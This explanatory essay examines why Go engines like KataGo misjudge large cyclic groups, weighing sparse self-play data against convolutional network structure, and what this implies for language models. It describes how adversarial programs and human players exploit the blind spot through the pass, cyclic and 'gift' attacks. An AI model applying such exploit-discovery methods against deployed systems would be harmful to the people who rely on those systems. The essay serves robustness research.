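# Narrow self-play data versus broad pretraining as an explanation for game-engine blind spots

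## Self-play, broad pretraining and the blind spot in Go engines

Go is a two-player board game that computer programs have played better than any human since about 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, is stronger still, and many professionals and amateurs use it to practise and analyse their games. In 2022 researchers found a way to beat it almost every time by steering it into a type of position that it evaluates very poorly but that a person with a few months' experience might well handle correctly.

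A weakness like this is a blind spot, a kind of input on which an otherwise strong system consistently fails and a competent human would not. One explanation for KataGo's blind spot is its training data. KataGo learned by self-play, generating its own data by playing against copies of itself, and these games may cover only a narrow range of the positions that the rules allow. Large language models instead begin with broad pretraining, in which their developers train them to predict a very large and varied body of human text, sometimes with images. If narrow data caused KataGo's blind spot, it seems that language models should have fewer blind spots.

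### Liberties, eyes and rings

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, and each tries to surround more territory. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture them. The British Go Association's *How to Play* defines a stone's liberties as the empty points horizontally or vertically next to it. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a string and share their liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole string comes off the board. Players use "group" more loosely, for one or more strings that belong together.

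An eye is an empty space inside a group. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone played in either one would have no liberties, and the rules forbid self-capture. A group that cannot make two eyes usually dies once safe enemy stones cut it off, unless it first captures some of the stones around it. Such fights are races, which players judge largely by counting liberties.

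A cyclic group is a set of connected stones that forms a large ring, typically around enemy stones. The opponent can capture it like any other group, by filling all its liberties inside and outside the ring.

### How KataGo trains on its own games

KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes its neural network, which takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, roughly a first guess at what is worth playing. The value estimates the chance of winning from that position.

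Before each move the program also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations. Each pass starts from the current position and works down the tree, at every turn choosing the move *c* with the highest score:

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions already examined after that move, P(c) is the policy's probability for it, n(c) is the number of earlier passes through it, and N is the total number of passes through all the alternatives. So the search favours moves with good results so far, as well as moves that have a high policy probability and few earlier passes. When a pass reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and the network evaluates it, which updates the averages for the moves leading to it. The number of positions an engine examines this way before a move is its number of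 visits, and more visits mean stronger play.

Training is a loop around these parts:

1. The current network, with search, plays whole games against itself. The program mixes random noise into the policy at the start of a search, with a quarter of the weight, so that it sometimes looks at moves it would otherwise ignore.
2. The program stores positions from these games, together with the way the search divided its passes among the moves and the side that eventually won.
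3. Training adjusts the network so that its policy moves towards the search's choices and its value towards the actual results. Search usually picks better moves than the bare policy, so the policy has something better than itself to copy.
4. The new network plays 200 test games against the current one. If it wins at least 100, it takes over, and the loop starts again.

Wu's main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, explain that self-play works so well because both players are always at the same level, so the difficulty rises as fast as the learner improves.

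The drawback of self-play is that the program's own choice of moves determines most of its training data. This affects coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible inputs the data includes, and how often. Go has something like 10^172 possible states, so no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them, and a network has to generalise from the kinds of position in its training data to other kinds. Wu varied the rules and board size at random, so KataGo's data is not narrow in every respect. But if neither player gains much by building a large ring, few games will contain one.

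### How a language model trains on human text

Pretraining uses existing text and involves no opponent or search. Developers collect web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code, forum discussions and other material, then remove duplicates and some of the low-quality material. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. The network is nearly always a transformer, a design in which each position in a text can draw directly on information from every earlier position. It reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

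The token that actually comes next then serves as the correct answer. If the model gave it probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Training changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, geography and chess without separate lessons, as far as they help with prediction. For example, a model that has stored the name of Mongolia's capital can much more easily predict the next word after "the capital of Mongolia is".

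Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings, and use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. This complicates any comparison with Go engines, because a fault in a finished chatbot may come from one of these later stages.

The argument about blind spots depends on where the training data comes from. KataGo's habits shape the games it learns from. A language model has no such influence over its pretraining text, which reflects what many people found worth writing down for many reasons. That text is far broader than one program's games, but it still has gaps, because people seldom write about what everyone already knows and cannot write about situations that nobody has come across.

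### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo, so it could not learn from its defeats. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but it could run KataGo's network on any position during training and play. It had no access to the network's weights.

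The researchers trained the adversary with a modified version of KataGo's own training method. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it drew the move from KataGo's policy. A network with random weights would lose every game to a superhuman opponent, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough, and finally raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits.

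The first weakness found was that KataGo passed too early. The adversary secured one corner, scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo passed too, ending the game. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won. But under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with, those stones kept the area from counting as its territory, so it lost. This pass attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a search of a few dozen visits was enough to stop it. Wang and colleagues then wrote a patch that prevents KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary against the patched program.

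The new adversary found the cyclic attack, in which it leads the engine to build a cyclic group that the engine wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the group. In one typical game KataGo, playing Black, put its winning chances above 90% before move 10. The adversary made a small group that looked dead, and over more than a hundred moves it drew KataGo into building a ring around that part of the board while surrounding the ring from outside. Up to move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move, but it did not and lost the game. In games like this, KataGo often puts its winning chances above 99% until one move before the capture.

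The attack works on the unpatched program too, at every level of search that Wang and colleagues tried:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The paper estimates that KataGo is superhuman at a little over 128 visits, so the adversary's 97.3% win rate is against a program that no human could expect to beat by ordinary means. More search helps KataGo, but even at 10 million visits per move it loses most games to the adversary, which uses 600. At 10 million visits, KataGo can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

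Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work for one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100). This is just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,881 GPU-days. The adversary is still a weak Go player. A co-author who is a novice at Go beat it, its rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server was that of a novice, and nearly any club player beats it. KataGo beats the best professionals, so the adversary's wins against it reflect a blind spot in KataGo rather than better overall play.

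Other Go engines share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines. In the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wu reported feeding test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third engine, MiniGo, and finding that all of them misjudged cyclic groups as badly as KataGo did. On Wu's account, the adversary won few games against other engines because it had over-learned KataGo's habits and could not reliably get a different engine to build the ring.

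Human play supports Wu's view. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, won again after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since beaten several engines the same way, including ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. That people can learn the method from examples and use it against different engines suggests that it exploits something the engines share, rather than depending on a freak sequence of moves.

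### A diagnosis and a prediction

The engines have several things in common, including their training method, their type of network and the lack of any opponent like Wang and colleagues' adversary. In the argument from data, the training method explains the blind spot, and this explanation is the basis for a conclusion about language models. These two claims need separate tests.

One explanation for the blind spot is that self-play was too narrow. Wang and colleagues conjectured that the pass attack worked because it led to games too unlike anything in self-play. After its last move in those games, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. The adversary's network, which was smaller but of the same general type, predicted the results almost perfectly, so such networks can judge these positions after training on them. This is decent evidence that narrow self-play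 explains the errors about passing, but it does not establish the same for rings. A more direct test is to add the missing positions to self-play and see whether the errors go away, as Wu began to do in December 2022.

There are two explanations, which could both be true. The first is the structure of the network. These engines used convolutional networks, which pass information only between nearby points, and counting liberties this way could go wrong when a group loops back on itself. (The KataGo project released its first official version with support for transformers in July 2026.) The second is training without an adversary. An engine that plays only copies of itself never meets an opponent that is trying to find its mistakes. Wu is a little over 70% confident that the cause is a convolutional network combined with a shortage of data.

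The prediction that broadly pretrained models have fewer blind spots could be wrong even if narrow self-play data does explain the blind spots in Go engines, because human text also has gaps and language models may have blind spots with different causes. The prediction could also be right for reasons unrelated to that explanation. Adam Gleave, one of the leaders of the KataGo work, discussed a related idea in the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. Gleave had been unsure how easy an exploit would be to find, partly because more pretraining data was known to make image classifiers harder to fool. After the Go results, Gleave expected less improvement in robustness from scale.

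A test of the prediction also needs to distinguish natural shifts from adversarial inputs, because broad data might help a great deal with one and very little with the other. A natural shift is a change in the inputs that nobody makes to cause errors, as when a model trained on daytime photographs receives pictures taken at night. An adversarial input is chosen by a person or a program because it makes the system fail. Gleave and colleagues give the examples of imperceptible static in an image and a distracting sentence in a paragraph. In Go, a large ring that forms by accident in an ordinary game would be a natural shift, but the same ring is an adversarial input when Pelrine builds it on purpose.

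The word "fewer" could mean at least three things. The first is a lower error rate on ordinary inputs. By that standard KataGo hardly has a problem, since people used it heavily for about three years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either weakness. The second is fewer kinds of failure, which is closer to what most people have in mind. That is hard to measure because the count depends on how hard people have looked and how finely they categorize what they find. For example, the cyclic attack came to light only after a patch had blocked the pass attack.

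Robustness could also mean that failures take more compute to find, which can at least be measured. The pass attack took about 20 GPU-days. An adversary that won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits took about 1,200, and Gleave recalled that the team had considered cancelling that run before the win rate suddenly jumped. On this measure, KataGo looks fairly robust compared with an ordinary image classifier, which an attacker can often fool within seconds. But an attack can take much less effort to reuse than to discover. Once the game records were public, a good amateur could learn the cyclic attack by studying them.

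## The case that narrow self-play causes the blind spots

Go players discussed the risk of gaps in self-play well before the cyclic attack. In the Life in 19x19 forum thread *Elf teaches us how to play the black hole vs LeelaZero*, Bill Spight recalled warning long ago of "self reinforcing blind spots". Another player replied that such worries had faded once AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind engine that learned without human games, easily beat the top professionals. Spight answered that this was fine if the goal was only to beat humans.

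The argument from data is that self-play leaves some kinds of position too rare for the network to learn, even with methods for reaching unfamiliar positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, mentions two such methods: playing a very large number of games, and searching moves that the program has seldom examined. KataGo's developers also fixed a fault that they believed was limiting the diversity of self-play games, according to the version 1.8.2 notes in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*.

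### Why a wrong rule costs so little

Wu thinks large rings matter in probably less than 0.1% of games, because a ring matters only if the group that forms it is not already safe for some other reason. In the rest, the network can judge groups well with a simple rule that adds up liberties along the stones and overcounts only when a group loops back on itself. A rule that also handles large rings would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and Wu presumes that it isn't worth it "while the frequency of large cycles in the data is so low".

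The simple rule can also be right by luck. In *Ars Technica article about go*, the forum user luigi quotes an earlier post in which Wu points out that a large ring often has enough liberties or eyes to survive anyway. In those cases the network's answer is right, so training doesn't correct the faulty rule behind it.

Some invented numbers show how small the cost could be, using the penalty of −log *p* for giving probability *p* to what actually happened:

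- Suppose a ring matters in one game in 1,000, and the network misjudges it in a fifth of that game's positions. The error then affects 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 of all positions.
- Suppose the network gives the eventual winner a 1% chance in those positions. The penalty is 4.6, where a good evaluation might cost 0.1, so the error adds 4.5.
- Averaged over all the training data, the error costs 0.0002 × 4.5 = 0.0009.

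Suppose the network could use the same capacity to judge ordinary positions slightly better, reducing the penalty on each by 0.001. The penalty on an evenly balanced position is about 0.7, so this is an improvement of roughly one part in 700. It would still reduce the total penalty more than judging every ring correctly.

The blind spot may hurt the engine even less in self-play, because both players share it. If the attacking side evaluates a capturable ring as safe, it will not try to capture it. The ring survives, and the result of the game supports the wrong evaluation. This is one way a blind spot could reinforce itself, as Spight feared.

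The argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that the two improvements compete for the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity could learn both, and even an improvement of 0.0009 might eventually be enough. So rarity explains the blind spot only if the correct rule is also hard to learn, which depends partly on the network's structure. Wu's diagnosis includes both factors. Second, the frequency estimate seems to rest on Wu's impression of professional games rather than on a count of KataGo's own games.

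Small rings partly test this explanation. The stones around a one-point eye also form a ring, and KataGo, which sees these rings constantly in training, has no trouble with them. But Wu notes that small shapes are also easier for a convolutional network to process, so the comparison doesn't show whether frequency or size explains KataGo's success.

### What happened when KataGo trained on rings

A better test is to change the data. In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from hand-placed positions that already contained cyclic groups. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the initial share was 0.08% of games. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more arrangements of stones that fooled the engine. KataGo still played both sides of these games, so it had to work out the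 right moves for itself.

Two months later, Wu reported a dramatic shift in the network's policy and value in many of these positions, and each new network was still improving on the last. Wu took this as a sign that such positions had previously been much rarer than a few tenths of a percent. In the invented example, suppose 0.3% of games start from rings that the network misjudges in four-fifths of the positions. The loss from the error then rises from 0.0009 to about 0.011, so learning the better rule reduces the loss far more than the small improvement on ordinary positions does.

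The seeded networks also played much better against the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a results page from the team behind the attack, reports that a network released by KataGo's project in May 2023 won 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search. The unseeded KataGo had lost all 1,000 of its games under the same conditions. This is strong evidence that the data matters, although the original adversary was a fairly easy test because it had overfitted to one network.

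The researchers then trained new adversaries against the seeded networks, starting from earlier versions of the cyclic adversary. These did much better:

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
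| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The cyclic adversaries won with variations on the old trick. The one trained against the May 2023 network moved the ring from a corner to the middle of one side. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the latest attacks to the seeds, but another adversary beat the May 2024 network by getting it to build a larger, oblong ring. Tseng and colleagues say a human can easily handle all these variants.

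The "gift" attack involves no ring. The adversary induces KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to recapture one stone, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, and a group that KataGo had treated as dead survives. A scarcity of training examples might explain this error too, because the rule rarely affects which move is best. But training on the seeded rings did not prevent it, so filling one gap in the data evidently does not fill others.

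Wu gives a later judgement in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview whose host says the attack research came out "a year or two ago". By then KataGo correctly evaluated the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but Wu also says that "from a fundamental research perspective, the issue is still unsolved". It is hard to solve because the features of a position can combine in so many ways. A race between groups depends on how many liberties each has, which of them they share, the size of their eyes, whether there are repeated captures to fight over, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. If ten such features could each take three values, there would be 59,049 combinations, and a ring can change the right answer in many of them.

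This is a reasonable defence of the data explanation, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, because any remaining failure could reflect another gap in the data. Wu also says that people can often grasp the idea from a few examples, whereas neural networks seem to need a great many. How much data is enough therefore depends partly on the network, and one that generalised better could have learned about rings from the same games.

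### Other positions that self-play rarely reaches

Special training has also taught engines to handle positions other than rings. In 2019 Wu tried similar training on Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a whole-board problem from a Japanese collection of 1713 that many players consider the hardest ever composed. Its main line contains a huge string of stones with only one liberty, which the opponent must not capture until the right moment. In ordinary games a player can nearly always capture such a string, and the engines of the time, including KataGo, missed many of the key moves.

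Wu described the experiment on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that supported KataGo's early training. KataGo started from an already superhuman network and trained for another week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of its games began from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games. A sixth of the problem games began from the problem's initial position, and the others began from later positions in human solutions and KataGo's own preferred lines. KataGo received no information about which moves people thought best.

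In the last few days of training, KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution. It also found new moves that changed the expected result from a Black win by 3 points to a White win by 1 or 2. It still misjudged some lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of search steps to find what seemed to be the right move. This is good evidence that ordinary self-play had left out something the network could learn. But Wu had supplied many positions from deep inside the problem, and did not know whether KataGo would have explored enough from the initial position alone.

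Wu had a similar experience with 9×9 boards. According to Go Magic, Wu trained a network for several months on a much wider variety of 9×9 positions, including many that KataGo had been getting wrong. The network improved a lot but still gave questionable evaluations in many side lines.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports comparable evidence from chess, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. The researchers tested it on puzzles that people had composed or collected to fool chess engines. The Challenge set has 15 puzzles that require several correct moves in a row. The Penrose set has 53, including fortresses, in which the weaker side can draw because the opponent cannot break through. AlphaZero searched a million continuations for each position.

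| How AlphaZero trained | Challenge puzzles solved | Penrose puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Self-play from the puzzles themselves | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Self-play from some Penrose puzzles, tested on the others | not tested | 88.24% |
| Self-play from one Penrose position, tested on another | not tested | 11.76% |

AlphaZero saw only the starting positions, never the solutions. It scored 96.23% on puzzles it had practised, which mainly shows that the network can represent the right answers. Its 88.24% on puzzles it had not practised is more impressive, but those puzzles were randomly selected from the same set, and training on a single position helped little with a different one. KataGo's results with rings are much the same, with seeding working well near the seeds and less well further away.

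Some of the remaining failures on the Challenge set came from too little exploration. When Zahavy and colleagues also started games from positions partway through the solutions, the score rose from 76.47% to 88.23%. Choosing moves more randomly during training raised it to 94.11%, or all but one puzzle.

### Why equal players may stop exploring

A full account also has to explain why self-play contains few captures of large rings. KataGo would gain a lot from knowing how to capture them, so one might expect self-play to discover how to do this and then produce many examples.

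The search makes the blind spot hard to correct through self-play. A network with the blind spot evaluates the ring as safe, so it gives low ratings to moves that prepare to capture the ring, and the search seldom examines them. A capture would correct the evaluation, but it may be dozens of moves away, and the search usually stops before reaching it. The opponent uses the same network and makes the same error, so it does nothing that would reveal the danger.

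Random noise helps self-play find single moves much more than long plans. Suppose capturing a ring takes ten particular moves, and a player that sees no reason for any of them plays each with probability one in five. It would play all ten about once in 10 million attempts, and Wu's 19-day main run had only 4.2 million games. Seeding avoids the problem by starting games much closer to the capture.

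*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) tests this more directly in two small card games, Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. In the basic versions, ordinary self-play learns strategies that are hard to exploit. The experimenters then made certain actions harder to discover, without changing the underlying card game, by requiring players to cross a grid to reach the square for each one. As the distances grew, ordinary self-play fell further behind a version that began some games from stored positions, and in Goofspiel it eventually failed altogether.

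Starting self-play from stored positions also helps in larger games. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) introduces Go-Exploit, which begins self-play from an archive of interesting positions. Go-Exploit visits more of the possible positions than standard AlphaZero and learns more accurate values.

More varied training is not always better, though. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training methods for a card game. In three comparisons using one learning algorithm, programs that played their current selves did 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points better than programs that played a range of their own earlier versions. The older opponents gave broader experience, but less of it concerned mistakes that the learner was still making. The comparisons measured overall performance, so the stronger programs could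 still have more blind spots. But the results suggest why a developer who wants a strong player might choose narrow training.

Tseng and colleagues use the exploration argument to explain the rings. An engine that faces only one opponent, identical in strength and reasoning, may explore less and get stuck with a poor way of judging groups. After finding that an engine with a different type of network was also vulnerable, they call self-play "a likely remaining candidate" for the cause. This process of elimination is incomplete, because elsewhere in the paper they allow that the weakness could come from deep learning more generally. Self-play also combines limited data with the lack of a hostile opponent, so even if it is the cause, it would still be unclear which part of it matters.

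### From Go engines to language models

If systems develop blind spots where their training data is sparse, and broad pretraining leaves fewer sparse areas, then broadly pretrained language models should have fewer blind spots than engines that learn only from self-play.

This is an inference from the Go results, and researchers behind the attack have drawn a more pessimistic conclusion. Gleave told Scientific American that if nobody can fix such vulnerabilities in a domain as simple as Go, there seems little prospect of fixing similar problems in ChatGPT soon. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so their success suggested that many other systems would be vulnerable. But neither argument is about the breadth of training data, so the original inference could still be right.

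This explanation has some merit. KataGo's documentation, which Le Bottin Linux's *KataGo* reproduces, reports that data from outside self-play brings mild benefits against some opponents. The benefits are more noticeable when people use KataGo to analyse situations that occur in human games but not in self-play. Pretraining also removes one source of blind spots, because a language model doesn't generate its own pretraining data, so its mistakes cannot exclude the examples that would correct them. This advantage is weaker in later training, when models learn from their own answers.

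But data that covers many subjects can still include few examples of the relevant positions. KataGo probably saw some large rings in training. If they mattered in just under 0.1% of games, Wu's main run would have included up to 4,200 such games, far more than a person needs to learn how to handle them. On Wu's argument, these games made up too small a share of the data to justify learning a better rule.

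Broad data can make each kind of problem a smaller share of the training data. Suppose a language model trains on 10 trillion tokens, and one in a million concerns a particular kind of problem. That is 10 million tokens, or roughly a hundred books, but it is a much smaller share than the misjudged rings had in the invented example, where they made up one position in 5,000. If a small share was enough for KataGo to keep a bad rule, a language model could keep many more.

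Two things might prevent this. Language models are far larger than KataGo, so there is less competition for capacity, and a skill they learn from one subject can help with another. For example, a model that learns to count carefully from computer code might count better elsewhere. But this works only if some of the data rewards the correct rule over the shortcut. If a famous riddle appears in the data thousands of times, and a version with one changed word and a different answer almost never appears, training will rarely penalize the model for repeating the famous answer, and more text about history or chemistry will not change that.

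Zahavy and colleagues came close to testing general variety against targeted data in another experiment. They trained a team of AlphaZero players within one network and rewarded all but one of them for reaching positions that the others did not. The team played the same total number of games as ordinary AlphaZero, and none of those games started from the puzzles. Variety made the team better at chess. Its best player scored 54% against ordinary AlphaZero, and choosing a suitable player for each opening raised this to 57%. The benefit was less clear on the Penrose puzzles. In a small training run, combining the players' answers solved about 3% more than the best player alone, but in a larger run it solved no more. Training on the puzzle positions had raised AlphaZero's score by more than 90 percentage points.

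## The case that the network's structure causes them

Wu attributes the problem partly to scarce data, but also thinks the correct way to judge rings is hard for a convolutional network to learn because of how such a network moves information across the board. If so, an engine with a different type of network might have learned to judge rings from the same games.

### Counting liberties around a ring

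A convolutional network processes the board in layers. Each layer calculates new numbers for every point, typically using only the previous layer's numbers for that point and the eight around it. Information therefore moves one point per layer. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which people whisper a message along a line. The network has to learn each step separately, because the layers do not share weights.

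A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the stones. If a total of 3 reaches a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own to the north, the total that continues west is 4. Other totals travel in other directions, and combining them at any stone gives the liberties of the whole group.

This works for a group that branches like a tree, because every total reaches the end of a branch and stops growing. A ring has no end, so the total keeps going round, and the network adds the same liberties again on each lap. In the forum post that luigi quotes, Wu says the network may count them two, three or four times.

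For example, take 12 stones in a row, and suppose that six of them each touch one liberty that no other stone touches. Now arrange the same stones around the edge of a 4-by-4 square, with enemy stones on the four points in the middle, so that the group still has six liberties. The table follows the total moving in one direction:

| Layers | Row: total at the last stone | Ring: total at any stone |
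|---|---|---|
| 12 (one lap) | 6 | 6 |
| 24 (two laps) | 6 | 12 |
| 36 (three laps) | 6 | 18 |

Totals moving the other way around the ring would add about as much again. If the ring has six liberties and is in a race with an enemy group that has nine, it will probably lose, but a false count of 12 or 18 makes it look safe.

KataGo's network has enough layers for this to happen on much larger rings. The version that lost to the original attack has 40 blocks, according to Tseng and colleagues. A standard block contains two convolutions, so a total could travel about 80 points, or twice around a ring of 40 stones.

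To count correctly, the network would need some record of which liberties a total already includes. Programmers sometimes forget to keep a similar record when they write a routine to explore a set of connected points. Without a record of where it has been, the routine works on a tree but runs forever on a loop. The faulty version is shorter and needs less memory, and Wu thinks networks settle on something like it for the same reason, given how rare large rings are. Wu's version of the rule also subtracts something when a group borders the same empty point from several sides, which corrects the count for ordinary bends in a group but not for a large loop.

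Wu gave Go Magic another example of a local rule that fails on rings. Players distinguish real eyes from false ones, which the opponent can destroy by threatening some of the stones around them. A common rule of thumb says an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a ring has two eyes that look false by this rule, but the group lives because the stones around each eye also connect the long way round the ring, so the opponent cannot capture some of them separately.

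A network that relied on the rule of thumb would underrate this group, while one that overcounted liberties would overrate a ring. Local rules can therefore cause errors in both directions, not just the miscount in the table.

### Breaking the ring

If the loop causes the error, breaking it should make the error go away. Wu broke the loop in many positions from the attack, and the error disappeared. This happened even when the edit kept the other important features of the position, including that the group inside had no way out. It also held whether the ring's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the group inside.

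One reader doubted Wu's account because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported the account. KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so Wu reasoned that the ring must cause the failure.

Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons using a simple position they had built by hand, a position from a game one of them had played against KataGo, and another based on one of the adversary's games. They changed each position slightly, then evaluated the original and the changed board using KataGo's network without search. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards "dramatically differently". As a control, they also made an irrelevant change to a position where the ring was already broken.

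These edits are good evidence that the loop triggers the error, but they do not show that convolution is responsible, because any network that had learned to add up liberties along the stones would fail on the same positions. The edits also do not reveal the calculation inside the network. Wu proposed the counting rule without direct evidence of it, and told Go Magic that people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

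An older experiment by Wu gives more direct evidence that counting is difficult. Leela Zero's network has to work out liberty counts from the stones because it does not receive them as input. Wu observed that networks do this well for small groups but poorly for large, sprawling ones. When Wu supplied the counts, a network's blind spots for shortages of liberties disappeared entirely, as far as Wu could tell, though it could still misjudge whether a group was alive.

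However, according to Wu's 2020 paper, KataGo's inputs already mark every stone whose string has one, two or three liberties. A string with four or more gets no count, so KataGo could still overcount a ring's liberties while there is time to save the ring. But this does not explain why KataGo often stays confident until one move before the capture, when the ring has very few liberties left. Part of the reason may be that some rings consist of several strings, each with its own count. Even so, miscounted liberties are probably not the whole explanation.

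### Is distance the problem?

The network might also fail because information takes too long to get around a large ring. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, suggested that convolutional networks might be unable to recognize rings in general, however much they trained. An engine that kept losing to rings in the top left corner could learn to avoid them there. The attacker would then switch to the top right, and the engine would forget what it had learned about the first corner while learning to avoid rings in the second. It could not avoid rings across the whole board, because, on Gwern's account, nobody can win at Go that way.

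KataGo's history partly fits this prediction, because the successful attacks changed the ring's place and shape as Wu added more rings to the training data. But the forgetting did not happen when Tseng and colleagues trained a KataGo network against nine adversaries in turn. With modest search, the final network still beat all nine in most games, possibly because its training data included games against the earlier ones.

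KataGo's network is not purely local, which is another difficulty for the distance explanation. Wu told Go Magic that one of the first improvements was to let the network combine information from the whole board within a single layer, since the best move in one corner can depend on a fight in another. Information can therefore cross the board quickly, but this may not help much with rings, because a summary of the whole board does not show which stones belong to the same group.

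Larger filters might separate the two problems. If each layer drew on a 7-by-7 square instead of a 3-by-3 one, information could move three points per layer. That should help if distance is the obstacle, but it would not stop the network from counting the same liberties twice. No one seems to have published a trial of this on cyclic groups.

Ladders are a clearer case of trouble with distance. In a ladder, one player chases a few stones diagonally across the board, leaving them one or two liberties at a time, and the result depends on what the chase runs into at the far end. Wu says the hard part for a network is learning that a distant stone, across empty space, could matter, which has nothing to do with liberties.

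Giving a network the answer to one problem can also create a weakness in related positions. When Wu gave the network information about which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, it stopped making mistakes in common ladders. But it got worse at rare positions where a player should start a failing ladder because the moves along the way help to kill other stones. The program searched these ladders less because they were marked as failing. Wu accepted this because ordinary ladders are at least 100 times as common.

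### A Go engine without convolution

The obvious test of the structural explanation is to build an engine with a different type of network. Wu had no idea whether a transformer would do better or worse. Tseng and colleagues tried a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches as it would an image. Each patch can get information directly from every other patch within one layer, so information does not have to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

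The 16-layer network trained from scratch with a method similar to KataGo's, learning only from its own self-play. This matters because earlier Go engines with transformers had learned from games played by humans or convolutional engines, and could have copied those players' mistakes.

The new engine was slower to train than a convolutional one and weaker for the same amount of computation per move, but the researchers estimated that at 32,768 visits it was about as good as the best professionals. *Vision transformer*, a results page from the same team, reports that at 65,536 visits the engine beat one professional, Yilun Yang, and split two games with another, Ryan Li.

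It also had the blind spot:

| Adversary | Engine's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% |
| Cyclic, retrained against this engine | 65,536 | 78% |

Even a 2.5% win rate is informative, because the original adversary had never trained against a transformer and plays so badly that it could hardly win one game in 40 by ordinary means. It had done about as well against ELF OpenGo, which is convolutional. The retrained adversary is much stronger evidence, and its extra training took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the engine itself.

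The retrained adversary's games differ from those against KataGo. They tend to fill the board, with the adversary's stones low around the edges and the engine controlling a huge centre. In one game the engine completed its ring on move 248 and captured the group inside on move 255. The adversary then built another group in the same space, and by move 283 the engine had lost the ring. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a cyclic attack, giving the surrounding groups plenty of liberties so that the engine would have to detect the danger early.

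After these results, Gwern conceded that the convolution hypothesis looked wrong, but noted that the attack on the transformer was visibly different, so the original attack might still be partly due to convolution. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the blind spot. Their experiment shows that an engine can have the blind spot without convolution, but convolution could still make the problem worse. The win rates don't show whether it does, because the two engines differ in strength and training. The transformer was trained with less than 4% of the compute used to train the KataGo network in the original attack. Tseng and colleagues also allow that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might not have the problem.

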